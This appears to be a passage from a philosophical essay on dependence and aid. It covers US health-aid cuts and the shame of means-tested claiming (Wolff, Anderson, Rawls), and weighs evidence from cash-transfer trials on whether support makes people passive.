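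International HIV aid fell by 18 per cent in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). Africanews' *UN warns funding cuts threaten decades of gains in fight against AIDS* (2026) reports that estimated AIDS deaths nevertheless fell from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000. Much of the damage may take longer to appear. PEPFAR carried out 14 million fewer tests in a year, and the share of people getting preventive HIV drugs fell by more than half in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia, according to Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026). UNAIDS expects new infections to rise in 2027 for the first time in years.

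Other losses came sooner. American cuts ended food aid for 2.4 million people in Yemen. Cholera deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from 409 in one year to 1,888 the next. Truthout's *Global Health Workers Describe Impact* links the increase to the end of USAID water projects in Goma, but rebels had captured the city in January 2025, so the war must account for some of the increase.

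Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that no children were dying on his watch. NPR's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (2026) describes Abdullahi Ibrahim, a ten-year-old in northern Nigeria whose clinic had given him free asthma drugs with American support. When that support ended, his parents could not afford the drugs, and he died during an attack. Brooke Nichols, who models disease at Boston University, told NPR that the cuts had killed more than 700,000 people in a year, but her total is a projection. Cases like Abdullahi's are strong evidence against Rubio's claim, though they cannot establish how many people died.

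### The new health agreements

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced the America First Global Health Strategy, under which it signs five-year agreements directly with governments. It had signed 32 by July 2026. allAfrica's *Trump's African Health Strategy Falters* puts the funding at about 40 per cent less, on average, than countries received before. Governments must gradually take over the cost, and the United States may withdraw future funding if they don't. Nigeria, for example, is to receive $2.1 billion and contribute $3 billion.

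At least some of the offers carried commercial or political terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Zambia blasts the U.S. over a $2 billion health deal* (2026) reports conditions on trade, disease data and religion. Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, said Washington had tied the health money to preferential treatment for American companies over Zambia's minerals. The outgoing American ambassador called the claim false and accused Zambian officials of diverting public funds. Health Policy Watch, a news service, has reported similar links to minerals in the agreements with the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) notes that many terms are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check such claims.

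Demands for health data led to more refusals. Zimbabwe walked away from a $367 million agreement in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Africa health chief says ‘huge concerns’ over data security in US deals* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* reports that Ghana rejected terms that included 25 years of citizens' health records, though Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state, which competes with the United States in Africa. Uganda accepted a deal, and in *Digital Colonialism*, Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026) quote the Ugandan lawyer Frank Ssekamwa, who thought his country would be exploited if it took the deal and people would die if it didn't.

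Zimbabwe and Ghana had more choice than the Sioux did in 1876, since both could say no without losing their whole food supply. But the ministers who refused were not the people most likely to go without medicine. A donor can fairly demand accounts from officials it suspects of theft, because that protects patients. Making an HIV patient's treatment depend on who gets a copper mine is much harder to justify.

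### The cut and the exposure

Suppose a Zambian woman began free HIV treatment under PEPFAR in 2005 and missed three months of it in 2025. Without aid, she might well have died years earlier, so aid did her a great deal of good. The cut harmed her because she would have missed no treatment if the aid had continued. Exposure to a cut was a separate harm, which she bore for twenty years even though her pills arrived every month until 2025. She had no guarantee of notice during that time. If donors had been bound to give two years' notice, her clinic could have found other money before the aid stopped.

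Exposure also affects how much harm a cut does. Suppose two countries each have a $100 million HIV programme, and donors pay 90 per cent of the cost in one and 20 per cent in the other. If donors halve their support, the first country loses $45 million and the second loses $10 million. Recipient governments share responsibility for this exposure. African leaders promised in 2001 to spend 15 per cent of their budgets on health, and few have done so. But the donor alone decides whether to stop abruptly. Nigeria's legislature responded unusually fast, adding $200 million to the health budget, but American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million.

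The State Department defended the cuts by saying that the old system had created "a global culture of dependency". That is a complaint about exposure, and Deaton would partly agree. But ending aid solves that problem only if people have another way to get what the aid paid for. The cuts ended Abdullahi's parents' dependence on USAID for his medicine but left them without it. The five-year agreements at least give governments time to replace American money, although Think Global Health's *Tracking the "America First" Bilateral Health Agreements* found gaps between what countries need and what governments have agreed to pay.

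## Self-respect and the shame of claiming

Most harms described so far come from a benefactor's power to stop paying or change the terms. But a scheme that pays a claimant in full, on time and as a legal right can still harm her if she first has to show that she cannot support herself. The donor on the imaginary island asks nobody to prove anything, but a benefits office may require medical reports, a list of failed job applications and an interview. The more precisely a rule defines who qualifies, the more a claimant may have to reveal.

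### Wolff on shameful revelation

Jonathan Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, argued that a scheme for helping people can undermine their self-respect even if it is fair. He was criticizing luck egalitarians, who think it unfair for people to be worse off through bad luck but not through their own choices. In a lecture published as *Some rules for a society of equals* (1999), he illustrated their view with Aesop's fable of the grasshopper who sang all summer and begged the ants for corn in winter. Luck egalitarians would say that the ants owe her nothing. But if she had been unable to work, or had no land, the ants might owe her some corn, so they have to find out why she is hungry.

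Wolff imagined someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful. She can't blame a shortage of jobs, and if she has honestly looked for one, she can't blame her own choices either. The remaining explanation is that she lacks the abilities employers want. To get benefits, she must "make out a convincing case that one is a failure" (quoted in Firth 2013, *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*). She has to admit this to herself as well as persuade the official.

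Wolff also objected that claimants who must keep justifying themselves to receive conditional benefits may feel that nobody trusts them, and that officials often treat them rudely. Better training could reduce the rudeness, but even a tactful official would need the claimant to show that nobody will hire her. The argument also implies that the shame is worst when unemployment is low, because in a slump a claimant can point to the factories that have closed.

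Wolff concluded that egalitarians have a reason to support unconditional benefits, although some people who choose not to work would then be paid. Suppose 100 people are out of work, of whom 90 cannot find a job and 10 would rather not have one. If the benefit is $10,000 a year, paying all 100 without testing whether they can find work costs $100,000 more than paying only the 90, or about $1,100 for each of the 90 spared the test. This assumes that nobody else gives up work, and it ignores the cost of running the test. Some taxpayers would object to supporting the ten however little it cost.

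He later qualified the argument. According to Firth, he suggested in 2010 that officials might assess people without shaming them, for instance by combining sensitive interviews with counselling, and he denied that unconditional benefits are always better overall.

### Anderson's letters

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) objected to the reasons luck egalitarians give for helping people. She imagined a State Equality Board that sends a letter with every compensation cheque. The Board tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than normal people's. It tells the untalented that others don't value "what little you have to offer in the system of production", and that the productive will therefore share what their superior abilities have made. It tells ugly people that the money is consolation because nobody wants to marry them.

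No luck egalitarian proposed sending such letters, but Anderson thought the insult would remain even if the Board kept its reasons secret, since people would still be getting aid because they were judged inferior. She distinguished compassion from pity. Compassion responds to suffering, as when the Red Cross helps victims of war on every side, including the aggressors. Someone who feels pity compares the other person with herself and thinks, "she is sadly inferior to me". Anderson wanted citizens to claim support as equals, because a democratic state owes all of them the conditions they need to be free.

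Wolff's argument works only if the claimant feels ashamed, whereas Anderson's does not depend on how she feels. A recipient who laughed at the Board's letter and spent the money would lose no self-respect, but the Board would still have insulted her.

Firth replies that Anderson confuses the value of a person with the market value of her talents. The Board could write instead, "Employers currently pay little for the work you do best. That isn't your fault, and this is your share." Most recipients would probably find little to resent in that. Luck egalitarians also compare benefits to insurance, and a family that claims for a burnt house doesn't usually feel that the insurer looks down on them. Better wording would help ugly people less, because the Board would still have to grade their appearance. So Anderson has a strong objection to compensating people for unattractive personal qualities,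 but a weaker one to insuring them against low earnings.

### Rawls and the value of contributing

People who lose their work may lose self-respect even if no official questions them. The American philosopher John Rawls made self-respect a matter of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a person's secure belief that her plan of life is worth carrying out, and her confidence that she can do so. A government can't hand out self-respect directly, so Rawls focused on what he called its social bases. *The Self-Respect Argument for Limitarianism* quotes his definition of these as the aspects of institutions that citizens normally need to have a lively sense of their worth.

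Scholars disagree about whether these bases include contributing to a shared economy. Stark (2012), in *Rawlsian Self-Respect*, quotes Rawls as saying that the public affirmation of equal citizenship secures self-respect. She explains that, for Rawls, people need others to value them, but a just society may still have unequal incomes, so it is better for their status to rest on liberties that everyone has equally. An unemployed man has the same vote as a surgeon. If equal citizenship is enough, living on a benefit need not damage anyone's self-respect.

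Stark interprets Rawlsian self-respect as the belief that one's contribution to social cooperation matters. In her example, Marty, a restaurant cook, need not think cooking is better than selling houses, but he does need to think it isn't pointless. She acknowledges that this departs significantly from Rawls's stated view. She also concedes in a footnote that a few adults may have virtually nothing to offer, so encouraging them to respect themselves in this sense would encourage a false belief. Rawls avoids this problem by assuming that all citizens are fully cooperating members of society, which leaves out some of the people most likely to depend on others.

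Rawls's later remarks give some support to Stark's view. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (1996) wanted society to act as employer of last resort. He thought people without long-term security and the opportunity for meaningful work would lose their self-respect and their sense that they were "members of society and not simply caught in it". Udell (2016) points out that although Rawls always favoured full employment, he never made it one of his principles of justice, because he assumed that citizens would be contributing anyway. Rawls had less sympathy for people who chose not to contribute. In 1988 he remarked that those who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves (reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work).

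A guaranteed job supports self-respect in Stark's sense only if the work is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* (2004) describes an unemployed man, Alf, whose government offers him a job that pays just enough for a decent life. If Alf repairs footpaths that people use, he can reasonably think his work matters. If he moves stones back and forth across a yard, he will soon realize that his wage is a benefit with a condition attached, and he may respect himself less than if he had simply been given the money. A job guarantee would therefore do little for the self-respect of a population whose labour nobody needed, though no such population exists today.

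People can also contribute through unpaid work. Rawls thought people's sense of their own worth depended partly on whether their associates appreciated what they did, and a retired teacher who runs a choir gets that appreciation without a salary. Anderson criticized egalitarians for neglecting people who look after dependants without pay. Equal citizenship is a safer basis for self-respect than contribution, since it doesn't exclude people severely disabled from birth. But many people also want others to need what they do, and equal citizenship alone doesn't give them that.

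### What a universal payment removes

Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job at 58 and lives on unemployment benefit. She may feel ashamed at the interview where she shows an official forty rejection letters. A neighbour who hears about the benefit may think less of her, which is stigma. She may also have lost her standing as a contributor, because clients no longer rely on her. These harms can occur separately. If she keeps the benefit secret, she avoids the neighbour's contempt but still faces the interview. An heir who has never worked faces no interview and may attract little contempt, but he may still wonder whether he is of use to anybody.

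A universal payment gives everyone the same sum without asking about their income or efforts to find work.

| Harm | What a universal payment changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shame in proving need | Nobody has to prove anything to get it | Assessments for extra help, such as a wheelchair or home care |
| Stigma from others | Receiving it no longer marks anyone out | Contempt for people with no other income |
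| Loss of a contributor's standing | Nothing directly, though it can support people who do unpaid work | The feeling that nobody needs what one does |

It deals best with the shame of proving need. Wolff and another philosopher, Timothy Hinton, added that people who have not had to prove they are unemployable can go on believing they are out of work by choice. Firth doubts this is much comfort. Someone whom dozens of employers have rejected is unlikely to believe it, and someone who does believe it may decide she is a scrounger. Firth also thinks a clear answer can help, because someone who knows she will not find a job can stop applying and turn to study, music or raising a family.

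A universal payment would probably reduce stigma but might not end it. Suppose everyone receives $12,000 a year, paid for by a 30 per cent tax on earnings. Someone who earns $60,000 pays $18,000, so she loses $6,000 overall. Someone who earns $40,000 breaks even, and someone with no earnings gains the whole $12,000. Everybody is a recipient, but neighbours can still tell roughly who is paying for whom. It is a separate question whether stigma would persist if nobody had any other income.

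A payment that is too low can cause a different kind of shame. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that living without shame and entertaining one's friends cost more in a richer society. A recipient who stops inviting people home because she cannot afford to feed them is ashamed of being poor, and she would feel the same if her low income came from a job. Her shame is a harm of deprivation, and a larger payment would remove it.

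### Experiments on stigma

Catherine Thomas and colleagues tested something close to Anderson's letters in an experiment reported in *Toward a Science of Delivering Aid with Dignity* (2020). They gave 565 residents of low-income settlements in Nairobi the same amount of cash and chose at random how to describe its purpose to each. Some heard that it was to relieve poverty, others that it was to empower them as individuals, and others that it was to empower their community. The recipients then chose between business-skills videos and leisure videos.

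The two empowerment descriptions left people more confident in their abilities and more hopeful about their prospects than the poverty description did. Only the community description significantly reduced stigma and led more people to choose the business videos. Since everyone got the same money, the wording must have caused these differences. But the researchers measured the effects of a single payment soon after people received it, so the results don't show how someone would feel after hearing the same words every month for ten years. In a separate study, Thomas and colleagues found that the community description did not make donors less willing to give. This matters because charities may believe they have to present recipients as helpless to raise money.

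Messages about stigma made less difference in an American experiment that Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli described in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015). They worked with the US tax authority, which wrote again to 35,050 people who, despite an earlier notice, had not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. These people had left $26 million unclaimed, or about $740 each. The researchers varied the letters at random. Simpler letters and letters that displayed the size of the benefit led substantially more people to claim. Letters intended to reduce stigma, for example by presenting the money as something people had earned by working, did not.

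This is good evidence that confusing paperwork keeps people from money they are owed, but weaker evidence that claimants feel no shame. The tax credit goes only to people with earnings, who claim it on a tax form, so they don't have to prove that nobody will employ them. The experiment also measured claims, not feelings, so a mother who was ashamed to claim the money but needed it for rent would count as a success. Jessica Lasky-Fink and Elizabeth Linos found in *Improving Delivery of the Social Safety Net* (2024) that wording meant to reduce stigma did increase tenants' interest in emergency help with rent. The effect of such messages may therefore depend on the benefit, and asking for help with rent probably feels more like admitting failure than filing a tax return does.

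### Whether attitudes should change instead

If people feel ashamed because they hold a mistaken belief, it may be better to correct the belief than to redesign the benefit. Firth makes this argument against Wolff:

1. People feel shame only if they believe they lack a quality that gives a person value in some deep sense.
2. So they are ashamed of lacking marketable talents only if they believe that a person's value depends on such talents.
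3. In an ideal egalitarian society, people would not believe this.
4. So claimants there could tell officials that they lacked talent without feeling ashamed.

In support of the first step, Firth observes that someone can long to sing beautifully and regret that she can't, without being ashamed of it. But many people already say talent has nothing to do with a person's worth, and still feel ashamed when nobody will hire them. Firth answers that they don't fully believe what they say. She compares them to a woman who insists that her partner is faithful but becomes jealous whenever he is late home.

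Firth thinks attitudes can change, since prejudices about race, sex and sexuality have weakened. She quotes Michael Wenham, who wrote about living with a motor neurone disorder. His self-esteem used to depend partly on what he did, but as he became unable even to help lay the table, he found that his family valued him no less. His experience shows that people can need a great deal of help without feeling worthless. It is less clear that the same change would happen with strangers, such as benefits officials, because Wenham's family already loved him.

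The argument is about an ideal society, and Firth accepts that existing governments should be careful with conditional benefits because claimants feel ashamed now. Even a successful campaign to change attitudes might take decades, during which people would still have to claim.

Defenders of unconditional benefits can also reply that institutions help to form these attitudes. Anderson complained that luck egalitarian policies turn private contempt into officially recognized truth. Firth herself relies on this influence when she argues that citizens of an ideal society would find it easier to hold egalitarian beliefs because their practices and public debates reflected them. If practices shape beliefs, a government that pays people only after they have proved that nobody wants their work may be teaching them and their neighbours to judge people by what employers will pay for.

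The Kenyan experiment offers some support for this reply, since the way an organization described its money affected how recipients felt about taking it, but it does not show that a benefit rule can change what a whole society believes. The reply also does not count against every kind of test. An official who asks a wheelchair user how many steps lead to her front door needs the answer to help her, and she can give it without suggesting that anything is wrong with her. A jobless claimant could similarly answer questions about what training or transport she needs, but under the scheme Wolff described, she would still have to prove that no employer wanted her.

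## Whether support makes people passive

A claimant who has to prove that no employer wants her may lose confidence because of the test, but many critics of welfare think the support itself does the damage. They argue that people who can count on a benefit stop looking for work, lose the habits that work requires, and raise children who expect to live the same way. People often use "dependency" both for this effect on character and initiative and for being in a benefactor's power, but either can occur without the other. A resident of the donor island might use her 20,000 dollars to start a boatyard and work sixty hours a week, though the donor could still ruin her by stopping the payments. A resident of the fund island might do no work at all and live on an income that no single person could take from him.

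The two claims also lead to opposite remedies. Critics who worry that support harms character may want to limit how long it lasts or require work in return, which gives the benefactor more control. Those who worry about that control may prefer a guaranteed payment with no conditions, which the first group would expect to make people even more idle.

Control can also make people act in ways that look like a character flaw. If a family will lose its benefit once it has saved $2,000, it has a good reason not to save. An observer who did not know the rule might conclude that the family could not plan ahead.

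### How "dependency" became a personal defect

In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon trace how the meaning of "dependency" changed. They explain that a dependent in England before industrialization was someone who worked for another person or belonged to another's household, which described most men as well as most women. To have an "independency" was to own enough property to live without working. Fraser and Gordon found no dictionary that recorded an insulting use of "dependency" before the early twentieth century. But dependents had low rank and few political rights, and by 1601 people were already ashamed to ask for public relief.

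In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, white working men who demanded the vote had to present themselves as independent although they worked for employers, and they came to define independence as earning a wage that could support a family. Paupers, slaves, colonized peoples and housewives did not fit this definition, and writers increasingly attributed their position to their character. For example, "dependent" had once described a colony's status after conquest, but nineteenth-century imperialists used it for a natural trait that they said had led to the conquest.

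American reformers in the 1890s began to say "dependent" instead of "pauper" to spare poor children the stigma, but the new word soon carried the same stigma. In the 1930s the government created pensions and unemployment insurance, which seemed to give workers back what they had paid in, and a separate programme for poor mothers, with means tests and home visits. Hardly anyone calls a retired person on Social Security dependent, even if she has no other income. By 1973 the future senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan was describing dependency as "normal in the child, abnormal in the adult".

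This history is a good reason to distrust the assumption that wage earners are independent and welfare recipients are not. The mechanics at Pullman earned good wages but were afraid to criticize their employer. Still, a word with a disreputable history can describe something real, and Fraser and Gordon themselves accept that being on a stigmatized programme may demoralize many people. The history of the word cannot show whether benefits make people less active, because that depends on how recipients behave.

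Fraser and Gordon also quote Edward Sparer, a lawyer for the American welfare rights movement, who separated the two claims around 1970. He thought relying on a welfare cheque was bad only if a better source of income was available. The real problem, in his view, was that recipients depended on "the whim of the caseworker".

### Murray on incentives and Mead on obligation

The Parliament of Australia's *Welfare dependency* quotes the American writer Charles Murray, who called welfare dependency "a state of mind as much as it is an economic plight". But his best-known argument, in *Losing Ground* (1984), doesn't rely on poor people thinking differently from anyone else. He imagined a poor young couple, Harold and Phyllis, expecting a child. In 1960 welfare paid little, and Phyllis would have lost it by living with Harold, so he took a dull job and they married. By 1970 benefits were higher,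 and the couple could live together without losing them as long as they didn't marry. Harold could now work only when he felt like it. Each decision made sense at the time, but after ten years the couple would still be unmarried and Harold would have no work record.

Murray added that reformers had taken away the status poor families once earned by supporting themselves. He reasoned that if nobody is to blame for being on welfare, nobody deserves credit for staying off it. As a thought experiment, he proposed abolishing all federal income support for people of working age. In *In Our Hands* (2006), he proposed replacing existing programmes with a grant of $10,000 a year for every adult. Nobody would lose the grant by marrying or taking a low-paid job, so this is less of a reversal than it seems.

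Murray had some experimental evidence. In the 1970s the government guaranteed a minimum income to several thousand families in Seattle and Denver and reduced the payment as they earned more. Husbands worked about 9 per cent fewer hours and wives about 20 per cent fewer. If a payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a job at $4 an hour raises a family's income by only $2 an hour, so some of the drop in hours was probably a response to that rule rather than to support itself.

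Murray's account of family breakdown is weaker. David Ellwood and Lawrence Summers pointed out in 1986 that the real value of welfare benefits had fallen since the early 1970s, while single parenthood had kept rising. Between 1972 and 1980, the number of black children in families headed by women rose by nearly 20 per cent, but the number on welfare fell by about 5 per cent. Murray could reply that benefits were already high enough for a single mother to live on, and that customs kept changing afterwards. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

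The political scientist Lawrence Mead thought incentives mattered much less. In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) he argued that most recipients believed they should work but often failed to, and that government had made this worse by paying them without expecting anything in return. He wanted officials to enforce work the way they enforce taxes and school attendance. A recipient who met the same obligations as other citizens could claim to be their equal. Mead was concerned with recipients' standing too, and his view has something in common with Stark's belief that self-respect rests on contributing.

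Work requirements increase employment. A large American evaluation in the 1990s randomly assigned more than 40,000 parents to welfare-to-work programmes or to comparison groups. Over five years, nearly all the programmes raised employment and earnings, but families' incomes hardly changed because they lost benefits as they earned more. These results support Mead's claim that many recipients could work if officials insisted. They are weaker evidence that recipients gained initiative, since a mother who attends a job-search class to keep her benefit may only be obeying.

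Another question is who has to meet the obligation. Agents on the Sioux reservations made men work for their rations, and they too said the requirement would improve the men. Mead can answer that American citizens elect the legislators who set welfare conditions, whereas the Sioux had no vote. But an heir who lives on dividends is also a citizen, and nobody requires him to attend a job-search class.

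### Long and short stays on welfare

The argument about character depends partly on how long people stay on benefits. In 1983 Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood studied the main American welfare programme for poor mothers, using a survey that had followed the same families for years. They found that about half of all continuous periods on welfare ended within two years, but that about half of the families on welfare at any given time were in a period that would last eight years or more.

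A hospital with two beds shows how both can be true. One patient stays in the first bed all year, while the second bed gets a new patient every week. Of the 53 people treated during the year, 52 (98 per cent) stay only a week. But on any given day, half the patients in the hospital are long-stay.

Welfare rolls work the same way. Suppose 100 families start receiving a benefit each year and stay on it for the lengths of time in the table. Once the programme has run for long enough, the number of families on the rolls equals the number who start each year multiplied by their average stay in years.

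| Length of stay | Families starting each year | Families on the rolls at any time | Share of the rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 50 | 12% |
| 4 years | 30 | 120 | 29% |
| 12 years | 20 | 240 | 59% |

Half the families leave the programme within a year, but most of those now receiving it will stay for twelve years, so its defenders and critics can both cite accurate figures. Both should also allow for people who leave and come back. In later work, Ellwood added repeated periods together and found that long-term receipt was more common than single periods had suggested.

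The longer a family has been on welfare, the less likely it is to leave in the next year. This does not show that welfare makes people passive, because people who are ill or have few skills may be less likely to leave from the start. Suppose half of 100 new recipients each have a 60 per cent chance of leaving every year, and the other half a 10 per cent chance. In the first year, 35 of the 100 leave. By the third year, most of those with the higher chance have gone, so only about 18 per cent of the remaining recipients leave, even though no one has become less likely to leave. To learn whether support changes people, researchers need to compare similar people who do and do not receive it.

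### Cash programmes in poorer countries

Governments in many poorer countries give cash to poor families, usually on condition that children attend school or clinics. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient*, reanalysed seven randomized trials of such programmes in Honduras, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco, Nicaragua and the Philippines. The payments ranged from roughly 4 to 20 per cent of household consumption, and most surveys took place about two years after the programmes began. They found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. On average, a payment worth about 14 per cent of consumption changed the share of adults working outside the household by less than half a percentage point. Their estimate for a similar new programme was much less certain, ranging from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of nearly 6.

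Those payments were too small to live on, and families could not be sure how long they would last. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in rural Kenya that comes closer to testing long-term dependence. The trial randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. In three of the groups, the charity GiveDirectly sent every adult unconditional payments by mobile phone.

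| Villages | Payment to each adult | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | $0.75 a day | 12 years |
| 80 | $0.75 a day | 2 years |
| 71 | About $500 | Once, in two instalments |
| 100 | Nothing | None |

The daily payment was enough for basic food and perhaps a little health care or schooling. Interviewers visited nearly two years after payments began. By then people in the three paid groups had received about the same amount, but only those in the 12-year villages expected another ten years of money. If expecting long support makes people passive, people in those villages should have become more passive.

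Households in the 12-year villages worked about as many hours as those in the unpaid villages, but they spent fewer of those hours on farm wage work and more on their own businesses. The 12-year villages had about a quarter more non-farm businesses than the unpaid villages, with nearly double the net revenue. The two-year payments led to fewer new businesses. One explanation is that people need a large sum to open a shop. A family saving $15 a month needs 27 months to buy $400 worth of stock, and two-year payments stop before then. People in the 12-year villages were also much more likely to put money into savings clubs.

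Residents of the 12-year villages were happier and less depressed than people in the unpaid villages, but they felt less in control of their own lives. This effect was smaller and not statistically significant in the other two paid groups. Banerjee and colleagues called the finding puzzling. People may feel less in control when their steady income comes from a distant charity, but the researchers tested many outcomes, and a few surprising results could be due to chance. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, though the team registered its main outcomes in advance, which limits selective reporting. These results cover only the first two of the twelve years.

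A smaller project in Peru shows that a fall in paid work does not always mean people have become passive. According to Down To Earth's *How £2 a day is helping Indigenous communities protect Peru’s Amazon rainforest*, 211 people in three Indigenous communities received nearly £2 a day for two years from November 2023. The share who left home for temporary work fell from 43 to 18 per cent, but about 30 per cent of households expanded the land they farmed, mostly by reviving abandoned plots. The share of households that could not afford nutritious food fell from 73 to 26 per cent. These figures compare the start of the project with its end, so a good harvest or better crop prices could explain some of the change.

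### Trials in the United States and Germany

Recipients in a richer country did work less. For three years from late 2020, OpenResearch, a non-profit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment made people 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and reduced their work by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a recipient received, the household earned at least 21 cents less.

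Recipients spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else. They did not move to noticeably better jobs, and the early improvement in their mental health had faded by the second year. Drawing on American trials, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute told Semafor that recipients worked less and enjoyed more leisure, with little sign of more successful businesses or lasting gains in mental health. His objection is fair to raise against anyone who promised that cash would pay for itself.

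The reduction of 1.3 hours a week is weaker evidence that recipients became passive. It amounts to about 16 minutes per working day, and most people would use some extra income to work a little less. Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for that leisure, but an employee who takes a longer lunch break after a pay rise has not become passive.

A German trial that reported its results in 2025 found no reduction in work. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and researchers compared them with about 1,580 people who did not receive the money. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had middle incomes. Both groups continued to work about 40 hours a week on average. Recipients were more likely to change jobs, saved more, and reported better mental health and more control over their lives.

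The German and American results conflict less than they seem to, because 122 recipients are too few to reveal a small change. If weekly hours typically vary by about 12 from person to person, a simple comparison of the two German groups would have a margin of error of about 2.2 hours either way, so it could easily miss a reduction of 1.3 hours. Many of the Americans also had children and irregular jobs, and may have had better reasons to cut their hours than a German who was single and worked full time.

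### Alaska and the Eastern Cherokee

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, typically between $1,000 and $2,000 a person, though the legislature can change the amount. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu estimated what employment would have been without the dividend, using a weighted average of other states that had matched Alaska's employment before 1982. They found that the dividend had not reduced the share of Alaskans in work, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

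Their explanation is that the dividend has two effects that roughly cancel out. Some people work less because they have more money, but residents also spend the money in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. A trial that pays a few people scattered across a city would detect the first effect and miss most of the second. This may be another reason the American trial found a reduction in work and the Alaskan study did not.

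The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began sharing casino profits among its members in the mid-1990s. Every adult received about $4,000 a year at first. Researchers had already begun to follow 1,420 children in the area, about a quarter of them Native American. Jane Costello and her colleagues reported in 2003 that behavioural problems such as fighting and vandalism fell among Cherokee children whose families rose out of poverty, but anxiety and depression did not. Randall Akee and colleagues later found that parents had not worked less. Children from the poorest households got about an extra year of schooling by age 21 and were less likely to commit minor crimes.

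These findings are evidence against the fear that unearned income teaches children to be idle. But the tribe held back children's shares until they were 18 and had finished high school, or until 21 if they had not, so some may have stayed in school to get the money sooner. The casino also created jobs. And because the tribe owned the casino and members elected the tribal government, their position was closer to the fund islanders' than to that of people who live on a donor's gifts.

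### Cash and power within the household

Support can also reduce dependence on somebody else. Fraser and Gordon note that welfare, despite its stigma, may let a woman leave an abusive partner without giving up her children. In the Kenyan trial, each adult received a separate payment, and a woman who left her husband could keep hers. In Blau's terms, the payment improves her next best alternative, so her husband should be able to demand less of her even if she stays.

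Support could reduce violence or increase it, since a husband who is losing control may use force to get it back. Gustavo Bobonis and his colleagues studied the Mexican programme that paid mothers whose children went to school. They found in 2013 that women who received the money were 40 per cent less likely to suffer physical abuse than comparable women, but more likely to receive violent threats without abuse. Some men may have used threats to get the money, and the figures for physical abuse would not include a woman who handed it over to avoid a beating.

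Less poverty could reduce violence by giving couples less to fight about. To separate this effect from that of bargaining power, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues examined an earlier Kenyan trial that chose at random whether the wife or the husband received the cash. Physical violence fell in both cases, which suggests that less poverty helped. Sexual violence fell only when the wife received the cash, which suggests that having her own money gave her more power to refuse. In the later trial, Banerjee and colleagues estimated similar falls in domestic violence in all three paid groups, but only the fall in the lump-sum group was statistically significant. A 2018 review found that violence fell in 11 of 14 quantitative studies of cash programmes in poorer countries.

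A result from Liberia, released in July 2026, shows that the way a programme treats couples can matter as much as the money. WFAE's *Needy couples got cash and a spending plan* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 2,300 households received $750 in four instalments, split equally between the partners. Half the couples also had a 45-minute session in which they agreed on four spending priorities and wrote them on a poster to hang at home. These couples were better off afterwards than those who got only cash. But among couples with a history of violence, those who had planned together reported more violence a year later.

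Sarika Gupta, one of the researchers, suggested that the poster made it easier for one partner to accuse the other of breaking the agreement, which is dangerous in a violent home. Planning may also have given women more say over the money and provoked men who resented it. The trial was not designed to test which explanation was right. The sessions did no such harm to most couples, but a woman already in danger may need somewhere to go more than an equal share in a household budget.

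### Conditions that no trial has tested

The longest of these trials promises support for twelve years, and nobody has tested a permanent income large enough to live on. Alaska's dividend has lasted for decades, but few people could live on it. A 30-year-old who receives $1,000 a month for three years will still need wages at 33, so she has reason to keep her job and her skills. With a lifelong payment, she might give up more work than the American trial suggests. But a short trial can also exaggerate how much people cut back, because some will rush to take time off before the payments end.

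Employers also still wanted workers in all these places. Recipients in Kenya opened shops because their neighbours had money and needed things, and Alaskan restaurants hired staff to serve people spending their dividends. Neither would happen in a supported population, a currently hypothetical group of people whose needs are met from AI output and whose labour nobody needs.

Perhaps the closest historical evidence on how people live when there is no demand for their work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930 and left most families without a job. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. Library borrowing fell by about half in two years, although it had become free, and men stood about in the street or walked more slowly than before. This looks very much like the passivity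 that Mead feared, but much of it could have come from poverty and shame. The villagers were living on a fraction of their old wages, their benefits were running out, and neighbouring towns still expected men to work. It is therefore hard to say how they would have spent their time with a secure and generous income.

The benefactors in the cash trials were also unusually undemanding. GiveDirectly, OpenResearch and Mein Grundeinkommen announced in advance how much they would pay and for how long, and they asked for little in return except answers to survey questions. Recipients did not have to please anyone to keep the money. The trials therefore measured what people do with support when the benefactor has promised not to use its discretion. To test the effects of subjection, researchers would have to tell some families that their payments might stop if they displeased the donor and then see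 which opinions they stopped expressing, but an ethics committee would be right to refuse permission for such a study.

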